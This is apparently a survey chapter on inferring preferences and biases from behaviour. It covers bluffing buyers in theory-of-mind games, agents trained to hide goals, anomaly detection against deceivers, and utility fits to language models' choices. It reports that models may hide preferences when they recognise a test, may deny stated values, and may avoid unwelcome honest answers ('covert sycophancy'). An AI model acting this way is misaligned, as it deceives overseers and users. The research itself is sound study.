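Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's program inferred preferences and biases together, but only biases that they had specified. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) asked whether a program could instead learn from data how a person plans. They give the example of a student who allows two weeks for a paper, starts a month ahead and still misses the deadline. A program that allows only for the wrong bias, such as an excessive weight on immediate rewards, might infer that he enjoys writing through the night.

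They first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This excludes planners that behave arbitrarily from one task to the next, but the observer still can't tell whether a person maximises R or minimises −R in every task. They therefore try adding one of two assumptions, either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

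In the version with known rewards, the program trains a neural network to reproduce the person's behaviour when given a map of the task and the reward function. It then keeps the network fixed and, for each remaining task, adjusts the reward function until the network's output matches what the person did. Shah and colleagues tested the approach on simulated agents moving around small grids. Some discounted the future hyperbolically, some were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them, and some planned only a few steps ahead.

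Learning the planner sometimes recovered rewards better than assuming the wrong bias did. But neural networks plan less accurately than exact algorithms, and Shah and colleagues found that this loss was much larger than the gain. They recommend combining data with what psychologists know about human biases. A better network than those available in 2019 could reduce the loss in accuracy, but the theorem implies that they would need a further assumption even with a perfect network.

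Known rewards are strong evidence if they are correct. If the seller knows that the shopper is trying to avoid sugar this month and she still buys cake when hungry, he learns that hunger can make her act against her goals. He can use this to interpret her choices next month, as long as hunger affects her in the same way. Skalse and Abate distinguish two cases by their data. Armstrong and Mindermann's results are about learning the planner and the reward function together from a single stream of behaviour, whereas Shah and colleagues learn them in separate steps.

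*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) turns the question round and estimates biases of attention from behaviour, including in realistic driving scenes. In its model, a person plans with a simplified picture C of the scene, containing only some of the objects, and their biases λ determine which picture they are likely to form. The estimate is the λ that maximises

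P(ζ | λ) = Σ P(ζ | C) π_λ(C | s₁),

where ζ is the observed trajectory, s₁ is its starting state and the sum runs over possible pictures. The reward function is not among the quantities that this maximisation adjusts. If a driver passes close to a parked car, the method can attribute this to inattention only because it doesn't consider that the driver might enjoy passing close to parked cars.

### Scoring goals by how well the agent achieves them

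Some proposals try to find goals by measuring how much of an agent's behaviour each candidate goal explains. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) counts a decision as directed at a utility function to the extent that we can predict the decision by assuming the agent optimises that function. This is useful for evaluating a goal that someone has already proposed. It is less suited to finding goals, because the greedy explanation, a reward for exactly the observed actions, predicts a fixed policy perfectly.

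One can penalise that explanation by subtracting the goal's complexity. AI alignment researchers have proposed scores of roughly the form

score(R) = −log₂ Pr(a random policy earns at least as much under R) − K(R).

A goal scores highly if it is short to describe and few policies achieve it as well as the agent does. The agent that wants nothing gets no credit, because every policy earns as much as it does. The anti-greedy agent also gets none, because it earns the least possible. Excluding these two agents rests on the normative assumption that agents are good at getting what they want.

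To see how it treats the greedy explanation, suppose the shopper chooses between cake and an apple in 1,000 situations and takes cake in 50 of them, with no pattern. Suppose also that the goal of eating apples takes 20 bits to describe. About 2²⁸² of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible policies take the apple at least as often as she does, so this goal scores 1000 − 282 − 20 = 698. Only her own policy fully achieves the goal of doing exactly what she did, so that goal starts with 1,000 bits. But describing it takes about 312 bits, mostly to list the exceptions, so it scores 688, ten bits less than the goal of eating apples.

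If the 50 situations are instead those in which she is hungry, the apple goal still scores 698. The goal "an apple, or cake when hungry" might take 30 bits, but she achieves it perfectly, so it scores 970. The score therefore counts random slips as mistakes but systematic ones as part of what she wants, and human biases are largely systematic. *Goal-directedness* gives a similar example of a wasp caught in a trap baited with sugar water. For fairly general measures of accuracy and complexity, the explanation that the wasp wants to be in the trap ranks above the one that it wants sugar. If the observer also scores planners, he can describe the shopper as wanting apples but having a weakness when hungry, but that takes about as many bits as saying that what she wants changes when she is hungry.

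*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* compares the length of a description of an agent's behaviour with the length of the simplest utility function that the behaviour would optimise. The utility function can be longer by at most a constant, because it can always just reward the observed behaviour, and it can be much shorter if many complicated rules serve one simple goal. This gap nearly disappears if the description is a program with unlimited running time, because "do whatever best achieves this goal" is then a short description once the environment is given. Counting computing time restores the gap, because a goal that is easy to define, such as winning at chess, can take a lot of computation to achieve.

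A different approach measures ability before looking for a goal. *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* proposes judging an agent's intelligence by how well it tends to achieve things that would help with almost any goal, such as gathering energy. An observer can then look for goals in what equally intelligent agents do differently. For instance, two of them might gather energy in much the same way, but one eventually makes paperclips and the other staples. An agent that digs ditches only to fill them in again is less intelligent on this measure, so the observer can count the digging as a mistake without first deciding what the agent wants. That would be wrong if the agent loved digging. The method also helps little with the shopper, because her choice between cake and apples hardly affects her resources.

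These proposals draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting something's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *preferences as an instinctive stance* points out that an observer who attributes preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences has a different purpose. Good predictions can justify treating the shopper as an agent, but they can't show whether bringing her cake would satisfy her preferences.

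### Looking at the mechanism

The theorem covers only what an observer can learn from a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which the algorithm behind the policy reveals more. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want to win his money and have judged from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. Wanting to win and wanting to lose are exactly opposite reward functions here, but both lead her to call.

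If Alice were a program, one could look at her code to infer what she wants. One version might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance is above a half. Another might estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below a half. The first appears to want the money, while the second appears to be pursuing Bob. With a human Alice, one would normally watch what she did when she knew Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that interpreting such evidence already relies on many normative assumptions.

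The theorem does not apply to this kind of evidence, because two agents with the same policy can have different mechanisms. If a brain turned out to have one part that represents rewards and another that plans, that could also support the critics' hope that the true goals appear in the shortest program for the policy. But the observer must know what the parts of the mechanism represent. The poker programs are easy to interpret because their variables have names such as "chance of winning". A brain has no such labels, and neither do the internal numbers of a language model, which researchers have to interpret by experiment. If an observer found a quantity in the shopper's brain that rises before she takes cake, they would still have to establish whether it represents how much she wants the cake or how hard she is trying to resist it.

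## Agents that hide their preferences from an observer

An agent may act differently when watched if the observer's conclusions will affect it. An observer who allows for biases and inattention may still overlook this. For example, someone who loves a house may act bored in front of the owner to get a better price. Alon and colleagues turn the fruit stall into a game in which the buyer has a similar reason to mislead the seller, and they measure how much her choice still reveals about her preferences.

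### Two purchases and a price

The game has three stages:

1. The buyer chooses between an apple and an orange at opposite ends of a corridor. She gets the reward of the fruit she takes minus the distance she walks to it.
2. The seller has seen her choice and knows both distances, but doesn't know her rewards. He sets a price for each fruit.
3. The buyer must buy one of the two fruits. She gets its reward minus its price, and the seller gets the price.

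As before, the two rewards sum to 10, and the seller starts out thinking every split is equally likely. The two distances also sum to 10, and so do the two prices. The apple's reward r therefore describes the buyer's tastes completely, and the apple's distance d describes the corridor. The buyer and seller meet only once, and only the buyer's first choice can affect the prices, so she has no reason to hide anything in the third stage.

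Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe and want. An agent's theory-of-mind (ToM) level is the number of steps of "what the other thinks I think" that it computes. The buyers in the game have levels −1, 1 and 3, and the sellers have levels 0 and 2. Each agent above level −1 assumes that the other is exactly one level below it. The buyers all have the same payoffs, and so do the sellers. No agent gets a reward for deceiving or for catching a deceiver.

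### The naive buyer and the trusting seller

The ToM(−1) buyer treats her two choices as separate problems and ignores the seller. In the first stage the apple is worth r − d to her, and the orange is worth (10 − r) − (10 − d) = d − r, so the difference is 2(r − d). She follows the softmax rule with β = 0.5, which gives

P(apple) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r − d))).

If the apple is 5 steps away and worth 7 to her, she takes it 88 per cent of the time.

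When both fruits are 5 steps away, she is equally likely to take either, averaged over all the tastes she might have, so the seller has one bit of uncertainty about her choice. Noise in her choices accounts for 0.46 bits of this, so the mutual information between her tastes and her choice is 0.54 bits. If the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, she takes the apple 87 per cent of the time. The seller's uncertainty falls to 0.56 bits, of which noise accounts for 0.33, so she reveals 0.23 bits about her tastes.

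The ToM(0) seller assumes that the buyer is naive. He infers her preferences from her choice using Bayes' rule, a method called Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and then sets the prices that maximise his expected revenue. If the apple is 1 step away and she takes it, his average estimate of its reward rises only from 5 to about 5.5, and the KL divergence of his new beliefs from his old ones is 0.05 bits. If she walks 9 steps to the orange instead, his average estimate of the orange's reward rises from 5 to about 8.6, with a KL divergence of 1.44 bits. A naive buyer in this corridor therefore reveals most of the information about her preferences on the rare occasions when she walks to the orange.

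### The bluff

The ToM(1) buyer knows how the trusting seller sets his prices, and chooses her first fruit with both stages in mind. Suppose the apple is 1 step away and worth 1 to her, while the orange is 9 steps away and worth 9. Either fruit would leave her with no net gain in the first stage, so a naive buyer would be equally likely to take either. But if she walks to the orange, the seller will think she loves oranges, and his expected revenue will be highest if he charges about 7 for one. If she takes the apple, his best price for an orange is a little under 5. Taking the apple therefore saves her about 2 on the orange she wants.

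Alon and colleagues describe three ways in which the ToM(1) buyer departs from the naive one. When the apple is within about 2 steps, she takes it even if she dislikes apples. When the apple is further away than the orange, she is less willing to choose it than a naive buyer is. At a distance of 7, a naive buyer takes an apple worth 7 to her half the time, but the ToM(1) buyer takes it half the time only if it is worth about 7.5. The seller then underestimates how much she likes apples and charges her less for one. When both fruits are 5 steps away, she takes an apple worth 6 to her only about half the time, while a naive buyer takes it 73 per cent of the time.

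All three reduce the mutual information between the buyer's tastes and her choice, most of all when one fruit is close. If she would take the near apple regardless of her tastes, her choice reveals zero bits about them, because the seller could have predicted it without knowing anything about her.

Bluffing takes the buyer little effort when the fruit she pretends to like is close. A seller who could rearrange his stall would therefore have a reason to put the fruits at equal distances. He would also have a second reason, because a naive buyer's choice is most informative at equal distances. Alon and colleagues leave this version of the game to later work, and note that it should allow the buyer to stay away.

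### The sceptical seller and the cornered buyer

The ToM(2) seller expects the bluff. He still uses Bayes' rule, but with the ToM(1) buyer's choice probabilities instead of the naive buyer's. If the apple is 1 step away and she takes it, he learns nothing, because she would have taken it whichever fruit she preferred, so he keeps his prior and charges the same for both fruits. As the apple gets further away, bluffing becomes less worthwhile for her, so he raises its price with the distance, though less than proportionally. Once the apple is further away than the orange, he treats her taking it as very strong evidence that she likes apples, because if she had liked them only a little more than oranges, she would have pretended to like oranges.

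This scepticism comes from applying Bayes' rule correctly to a buyer who bluffs. It differs from stubbornness because the seller ignores her choice of the near apple even when it supports what he already believes. Suppose he suspected from the start that she liked apples. Seeing her take the near apple would make a trusting seller more confident of this, but not a sceptical one. Alon and colleagues compare his behaviour to deliberate ignorance, or choosing to disregard information, which other researchers have studied in people.

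The ToM(3) buyer knows that the seller is sceptical, but can do little about it. If she walked to the orange she prefers instead of taking the near apple, he would charge her a high price for oranges. She therefore behaves much as the ToM(1) buyer does, and can use further small deceptions only when the fruits are roughly equidistant. There, she tends to reveal less at the distances where the ToM(1) buyer reveals more, and vice versa. Alon and colleagues suggest that she is trying to hide what the ToM(1) buyer reveals. Overall, she reveals about as little as the ToM(1) buyer, which they take as a hint that each further level of reasoning brings a smaller advantage, at least in games like this one.

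However, the game limits the buyer's strategies. She has two options and one meeting, and the rewards must sum to 10, so she can't like both fruits or dislike both. A richer game might give the ToM(3) buyer more strategies. The results also come entirely from simulations, and Alon and colleagues say that researchers still have to find out how closely people or animals follow them. As suggestive evidence, they cite scrub jays, which protect their food stores when another bird has watched them hide the food, but only if they have stolen food themselves. They also cite a study in which young children who had been honest began to lie after training in theory of mind.

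High levels also require a lot of computation. If an agent considers M possible models of the other, an agent at level k must solve on the order of Mᵏ planning problems. With ten models, an agent at level three must solve about a thousand. Alon and colleagues cite an estimate that humans reason at an average depth of 1.6 levels.

### Hiding and misleading

A buyer can reveal nothing about her preferences without deceiving the seller. Alon and colleagues measure how wrong the seller is about her using the KL divergence of her actual policy from the policy he assumes she follows. Suppose the apple is 1 step away and she always takes it, but the seller thinks she is naive. If apples are worth nothing to her, he would expect her to take it only 27 per cent of the time, and the divergence is 1.89 bits. If they are worth 9 to her, he would expect her to take it almost every time, and the divergence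 is almost zero. The average over all her possible tastes is 0.26 bits.

The table gives all three measures in bits for this corridor. The bluffing buyer always takes the near apple, and the seller's update is the one he makes when he sees her take it.

| Buyer and seller | Revealed by her choice | Seller's update | Error in the policy he assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive buyer, trusting seller | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0 |
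| Bluffing buyer, trusting seller | 0 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Bluffing buyer, sceptical seller | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row the seller changes his beliefs even though her choice contains no information. In the third his scepticism stops him from drawing false conclusions, but he still knows no more about the tastes she hides.

A buyer can also mislead without hiding anything. Suppose both fruits are 5 steps away and she follows the naive rule with the fruits swapped, so that she usually takes the one she likes less. Her choice still carries 0.54 bits. A trusting seller will get her tastes backwards, but one who knows about the swap will learn as much as he would from a naive buyer. The swap misleads the seller only until he finds out about it, whereas always taking the near apple hides her tastes even from a seller who knows her rule.

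Kopp, Korb and Mills (2018), in *Information-theoretic models of deception*, draw a similar distinction using Shannon's theory of communication channels. A channel's capacity, the most information it can carry, depends on its bandwidth and on the strength of the signal relative to the noise. A deceiver can reduce the capacity by weakening the signal, adding noise or blocking the channel. For example, a card player might sit in front of a bright window so that opponents can't read his face. The deceiver can instead leave the channel intact and send a false message that closely resembles a true one. Another method, which includes political spin, is to change how the victim interprets messages.

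In Kopp and colleagues' account, hiding something can also create a false belief if the victim doesn't notice that anything is hidden, as when the trusting seller faces a bluffing buyer. They also simulated populations playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Even a few deceivers could push a population towards constant betrayal, but whether the deceivers survived depended heavily on how much payoff they lost by deceiving. In the fruit game, this loss is the reward that the buyer gives up in the first stage.

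### Pooling and separating

Economists study such problems as signalling games. A sender who knows her own type acts, and a receiver who doesn't know it sees her action and responds. In equilibrium, the receiver forms beliefs by applying Bayes' rule to the sender's actual strategy. In a pooling equilibrium, every type acts the same way, so the mutual information between type and action is zero. In a separating equilibrium, each type acts differently, so the action reveals the type completely and the mutual information equals the entropy of the type.

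Which of these occurs depends on how much an agent loses by imitating another type. Suppose buyers are equally likely to be apple-lovers or orange-lovers, and the apple is so close that apple-lovers always take it. The seller charges 7 for the fruit he is sure a buyer prefers and 3 for the other, or 5 for each if he can't tell. An orange-lover will later buy an orange whichever fruit she takes first. If orange-lovers normally walk to the orange, one who takes the apple passes for an apple-lover and pays 3 for her orange instead of 7. She will therefore take the apple unless doing so leaves her more than 4 worse off in the first stage. If it does, the types separate, and the choice reveals one bit.

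If everyone takes the apple, an orange costs 5, but an orange-lover who reveals her preference by walking to the orange pays 7. Hiding her preference saves her 2, so she keeps taking the apple if doing so costs her less than that, and the choice then reveals nothing. If taking the apple costs between 2 and 4, orange-lovers take it some of the time. If they take it half the time, the choice reveals 0.31 bits about an agent's preference.

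In an equilibrium, the seller is always right about the buyer's strategy, so the error in the policy he assumes is zero. When buyers with different tastes make the same choice, which is called pooling, he can't learn their tastes from it, but he isn't deceived. Agents with theory-of-mind levels can be wrong about each other, and each gains by reasoning one level deeper than the other. Even so, the ToM(3) buyer and the sceptical seller come close to pooling when the apple is near. She takes it whatever her tastes, so he learns nothing from her choice, and she would pay more for her favourite fruit if she did anything else.

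### Secrecy as part of the reward

An agent can also learn to hide its goals without modelling an observer. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, train an agent called Alice to maximise

expected reward + w × I(action; goal | state),

where the last term is the mutual information between her goal and her action in a given state. (They call the weight β, but it has nothing to do with the inverse temperature.) A positive w trains her to reveal her goal, and a negative w trains her to hide it.

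The mutual information equals the average KL divergence between Alice's policy for her current goal and her average policy over all her goals. When w is negative, the objective therefore has the same form as Ortega and Braun's, which is expected utility minus a penalty for departing from a default. The default here is Alice's average policy, which is how someone who didn't know her goal would expect her to act.

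In one experiment by Strouse and colleagues, an agent called Alice moved around a grid of 25 squares, and her goal was either the top left corner or the top right. When she was trained to share her goal, she moved sideways towards it at once. When she was trained to hide it, she went straight up for as long as she could before turning towards it. A second agent, Bob, had to work out the right corner by watching her. He took about 30 per cent longer to get there when she hid her goal than when she shared it.

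Alice could hide her goal on this grid without taking a longer route, because going up first is as short as going sideways first. In a second game, hiding it required a detour. Alice needed a key to open the right one of two doors, and could take either the key for that door or a master key that was further away. Without the information term, she always took the shortest route, and Bob beat or tied with her practically every time. When Strouse and colleagues trained her to hide her goal, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs. Bob then beat or tied with her much less than half the time.

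This method is useful when training against a real opponent would be expensive or dangerous. But an agent that values secrecy for its own sake will give up reward to keep its preferences hidden even if the observer is harmless, or too simple to use what the agent reveals. The objective also rewards hiding information but not misleading the observer. If Alice always headed first for the wrong corner, she might mislead Bob, but the mutual information would be as high as if she had headed straight for the right one, so a negative w would discourage this strategy. The ToM(1) buyer, by contrast, hides or misleads only when this improves her total payoff.

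Alon and colleagues argue that deception in their game requires opposed interests as well as theory of mind. The buyer wants low prices and the seller wants high ones. If the seller instead wanted to stock whatever the buyer liked best, a buyer who could predict his inferences would make her tastes as clear as possible. Even in the original game, the buyer would behave naively if the seller could convincingly promise to ignore her first choice when setting prices. He would then learn up to 0.54 bits about her tastes, but couldn't use this information to charge her more.

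To hide its preferences, an agent must also know that someone is observing it. A language model may know this if it recognises a test. Alon and colleagues mention online pricing, recommender systems and conversations between people and language models as situations where the two sides' interests may partly conflict.

### When suspicion is misplaced

The sceptical seller does well because he is right about the buyer's level. If he faced a naive buyer, he would dismiss honest evidence. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) study errors of this kind with a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of some money. If the receiver accepts, both keep their shares, and otherwise neither gets anything.

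The simplest senders either make random offers or bargain by starting low and offering more after each refusal. A ToM(0) receiver tries to tell which kind it is facing. It refuses a bargainer's offers until they improve, but accepts any adequate offer from a random sender, because refusing would achieve nothing. A ToM(1) sender exploits this by opening with a fairly generous offer, which a bargainer would never make. Once the receiver takes it for a random sender, it can offer very little for the rest of the game. A ToM(2) receiver recognizes this deception and gets a larger share.

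The ToM(2) receiver does worse when the sender is simple. It takes about five rounds to recognise a random sender, while the ToM(0) receiver takes two. It has more trouble with a sender that actually bargains. Because it expects a clever sender to open generously, it mistakes a bargainer that opens low for a random sender and accepts most of its later offers. The bargainer improves its offers only after a refusal, so they stay low, and the receiver never sees the evidence that would correct its mistake.

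Alon and colleagues propose that paranoia may involve this sort of overuse of theory of mind rather than a lack of it. Their simulations show that this mechanism is possible but include no patient data. The example also matches paranoia only partly, since the receiver loses money by being too compliant, not by being hostile. Part of the problem comes from assuming that every agent is exactly one level below its observer. An observer who gave some probability to every lower level could recognise when a sender is simple.

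### Noticing behaviour that doesn't fit

An observer can't protect himself in the same way against an agent that reasons at a higher level than he does, because the possibilities he considers don't include such an agent. He may still notice that something is wrong, and Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) build on this in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*. They compare the observer to a guard ant that might detect a parasite disguised as an ant by noticing that it eats instead of working.

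A method called ℵ-IPOMDP adds two checks to the observer's usual inference. The first tests whether the other agent's actions look typical of any type the observer knows. For instance, a sender who pretends to be random but keeps making the same low offer produces a sequence that is too regular, which a file-compression program can detect. The second tests whether the observer's total reward is within the range he should expect from each type. If no known type passes both checks, he stops relying on his model and switches to a defensive policy. In the ultimatum game, he refuses every further offer, at a cost to both sides.

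A deceiver that can predict this response has a reason to make better offers. In one set of simulations, the method reduced the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's by more than 40 per cent. But under some settings the receiver's own reward fell by more than half, because the sender triggered the refusals or the two never reached a deal. Strict settings also led the receiver to refuse offers from senders that really were choosing at random. Alon and colleagues found no single setting that worked best against every kind of sender.

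A sender that knows how the checks work can calculate what would trigger them and vary its offers just enough to avoid detection. It can then continue to hide its preferences, but it has to give away more money. If the checks do detect it, the receiver learns that none of its models fits the sender, but not what the sender wanted.

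## Fitting preferences to the choices of language models

Language models are convenient subjects for choice experiments because an experimenter can ask one thousands of questions, each in a new conversation, so that no answer affects the next. Since 2025, several research groups have fitted utility functions to models' choices, using methods that economists and psychologists developed for people. The fits are often good, but a model's choice can also depend on the order of the options or the wording of the question.

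### From answers to scores

A typical experiment has five steps:

1. The experimenter writes a set of options, such as outcomes or tasks, and picks pairs to compare. A set of 500 has 124,750 possible pairs, so the experimenter may use the model's earlier answers to choose the most informative ones.
2. The model sees two options, labelled A and B, and must pick one. The experimenter randomises the order or shows both orders, because many models favour one position.
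3. The experimenter gives each option a score and adjusts the scores until they predict the model's answers as well as possible.
4. The experimenter checks the scores against answers that were not used to fit them.
5. The experimenter counts preference cycles among triples of options.

The most common way to turn scores into predictions is the Bradley–Terry model, which is softmax choice between two options with β = 1. If x and y have scores s(x) and s(y), the probability of picking x is

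P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(x) − s(y)))).

Researchers often multiply the scores by 400/ln 10, or about 174, to put them on the Elo scale used in chess. The probability that the model picks the higher-scored option is then 1/(1 + 10^(−g/400)), where g is the gap in Elo points. With a gap of 600, the model picks that option 97 per cent of the time. An observer who knows the gap, but thinks either option is equally likely to have the higher score, learns 0.80 bits from one answer. With a gap of 100, the model picks the higher-scored option only 64 per cent of the time, and the observer learns 0.06 bits.

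An alternative is the Thurstonian model, a random utility model in which the utility of each option follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of picking x is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each option has its own variance, so the fit can allow for options that the model judges erratically.

A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. But a good fit and few cycles show only that some ranking predicts the answers. A program that always picked the alphabetically first option would fit a ranking perfectly and produce no cycles.

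### Choices between imagined outcomes

Much of this work builds on *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), who wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked 23 models which of two states they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders, and fitted Thurstonian utilities to the combined answers. More capable models, as measured by the exam-style benchmark MMLU, made more decisive choices, and the fitted utilities predicted those choices better. Cycles also became rarer, falling below 1 per cent of triples for the largest models.

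Larger models were also more consistent about gambles, in that the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. This held even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average over the individual candidates. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict utilities by fitting simple formulas, called linear probes, to the models' internal activity. In the largest models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This is evidence about how the models choose as well as what they choose, although a probe can find information that the model does not use when it chooses.

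Their most contentious findings concern what the models value. They asked models to compare different numbers of lives in different countries, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives. From these curves they calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They also found that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny such preferences if someone asks about them directly.

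The exchange rates depend heavily on the slope a, which measures how strongly the model responds to the number of lives. If two countries have the same slope, the exchange rate between them is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a), so a rate of ten means that the gap between the b's is 2.3 times the slope. If the model responded half as strongly to the number of lives but favoured one country by the same amount, the rate would be a hundred. A large exchange rate can mean that the model strongly favours one country, or that it mildly favours one and responds weakly to numbers. Neither would be reassuring in a model that had to allocate medical aid, but only the first fits the usual reading of the result.

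Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method as eliciting stated preferences. The outcomes the model chooses don't actually happen, so its answers may reflect what it has learned about how such questions are usually answered. They argue that the consistency of the answers is evidence of a value system rather than repetition of training data. But training data could also produce consistent answers, and they suggest that shared training data explains why larger models have similar utilities.

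### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) set out to study choices that have consequences for the model. They tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each trial, the model named its choice on the first line of its response and then had to do the task it picked.

They compare this to experiments in which economists pay people according to their choices, so that people do best by choosing what they really want. The comparison is imperfect because money motivates most people whatever the experiment is about, whereas here the only stake is the task itself. Having to do the task gives a model a reason to name the one it prefers only if it cares which task it does, so the design cannot show that a model cares about its tasks.

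The choices are still revealed preferences in the ordinary sense, since both tasks are available and the model gets the one it picks. Wang and colleagues claim only this; they define a preference as a stable disposition to choose, much as Binmore does, and take no position on whether models have experiences. One could test whether the requirement to do the task affects the choices by asking the same questions without it.

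Anthropic has run similar tests on Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos, and has reported the models' revealed task preferences in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. Wang and colleagues note that these reports cover only one family of models and five dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency.

In their first experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Three kinds of task were tedious and three were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. The researchers compared choices at equal lengths of output so that a general dislike of long answers would not affect the result. Models usually picked the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. This difference tended to be larger in more capable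 models, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do. The second correlation could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, but models that avoided errors would make similar choices. Temperature conversions, Roman numerals and alphabetical lists have correct answers, and the models had to produce them without showing any working. A longer list gives a model more chances to make a mistake, whereas a metaphor cannot be wrong in the same way. Adding tedious tasks that are almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out a list, could separate the two explanations.

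The second experiment used 20 questions from the website Quora in each of nine categories, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice, and 20 questions written by a language model in a category called leisure. To create the leisure questions, the researchers first let all 20 models write about anything they liked. A language model labelled 336 of the 400 resulting essays as contemplative, and the most frequent themes were memory and attention. The researchers then had a language model write casual questions that might have prompted essays like these.

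Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to every other category, often by hundreds of Elo points. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next, while ethical judgements and product recommendations ranked low for all 20 models. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite category was typically over 600 points. The models largely agreed with each other, with a median correlation of 0.79 between two models' rankings of the categories.

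To find out what made questions attractive, Wang and colleagues labelled a larger set of 514 questions on 15 features and estimated each feature's effect, holding the others constant. The table shows four of these effects, pooled across models, as the probability that a model picks a question with the feature over an otherwise similar question at the lowest level of that feature.

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo | Probability of picking it |
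|---|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| An answer has a high risk of causing harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| The question is obscene | −463 | 7% |

Wang and colleagues call avoiding unwelcome truths "covert sycophancy". Earlier models flattered their users openly, but the researchers suggest that newer ones avoid questions where an honest answer would disappoint the user.

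Wang and colleagues estimated each model's preferences using labels that the model itself had assigned, and the models agreed only moderately on those labels. If a model is reluctant to answer a question for some other reason, that reluctance might also lead it to label the honest answer as unwelcome. The effects were strongest with each model's own labels. Wang and colleagues take this as further evidence of aversion, but it would also happen if reluctance affected the labels. The overall pattern remained when they instead used the most common label from all 20 models. The size of the obscenity effect is less certain, because 94 per cent of the obscenity labels were "none".

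The third experiment used professional tasks from GDPval, which OpenAI collected from 44 occupations. Models ranked professional, scientific and technical work highest and real estate lowest. Their rankings of the nine sectors had a median correlation of 0.53, showing less agreement than for questions. To save money, the researchers cut off each response after 300 tokens (words or word fragments), but this information was not available to the models when they chose.

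Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. Developers want models to do tedious work, and nothing obvious in training would make a model dislike real estate. This is good evidence that developers did not intend the preferences, but training could still have caused them as a side effect. Models may also have picked up attitudes towards estate agents from human writing. Telling these causes apart would require comparing finished models with the versions that existed before developers trained them to be assistants, which Wang and colleagues did not have access to.

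### When the order decides

In both the question and the occupational experiments, many models strongly favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Wang and colleagues allow for this by adding a term α to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the log odds of picking the first option are

s(first) − s(second) + α.

On the occupational tasks, α for Llama 3.3 70B was 964 Elo points, so the model would pick the first of two equally preferred tasks 257 times as often as the second. If it prefers one task by 600 points, it will pick that task almost every time when it comes first, but only 11 per cent of the time when it comes second. An experimenter who averaged over both orders would see it pick the preferred task 55 per cent of the time, and might conclude that it was nearly indifferent. Fitting α recovers the 600-point gap, provided that the bias is the same for every pair.

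Some models' biases reversed direction between experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second of two questions but the first of two occupational tasks. Models that reason before answering had smaller biases, averaging about 100 points in both experiments. Other models averaged 230 points on the questions and 417 on the tasks.

Position bias also complicates the claim that more capable models are more coherent. Like Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that more capable models produced fewer cycles. On the questions, the correlation between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67, and it was still −0.60 when they excluded models with a position bias of 200 points or more. On the occupational tasks, however, excluding these models left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily arise by chance in a group of 13 models.

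They regard the figures for all the models as more representative, because a model whose choices form cycles is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for judging how reliably a model will choose. But the filtered figures are more relevant to whether capable models have better-ordered preferences about the tasks themselves, and they support that claim for questions but not for occupational work. Cycles are also a harsh measure here because each model answered at a temperature of 1, which leaves its choices partly random. Even a model with fixed scores would sometimes produce a cycle among options with about equal scores.

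### Reading preferences from logits

For some models, an experimenter can measure the strength of a preference without asking the same question many times. A language model picks each token by applying the softmax rule to its logits, with β = 1/τ, where τ is the temperature. If the model must answer A or B, and these tokens have logits u_A and u_B, then

log(P(A)/P(B)) = (u_A − u_B)/τ.

The gap between the logits therefore corresponds to a utility difference. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use this to study attitudes to risk. They gave 12 models a series of choices between two investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, and required a one-token answer. They read the logits directly for the seven models with public weights and mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated answers for the other five.

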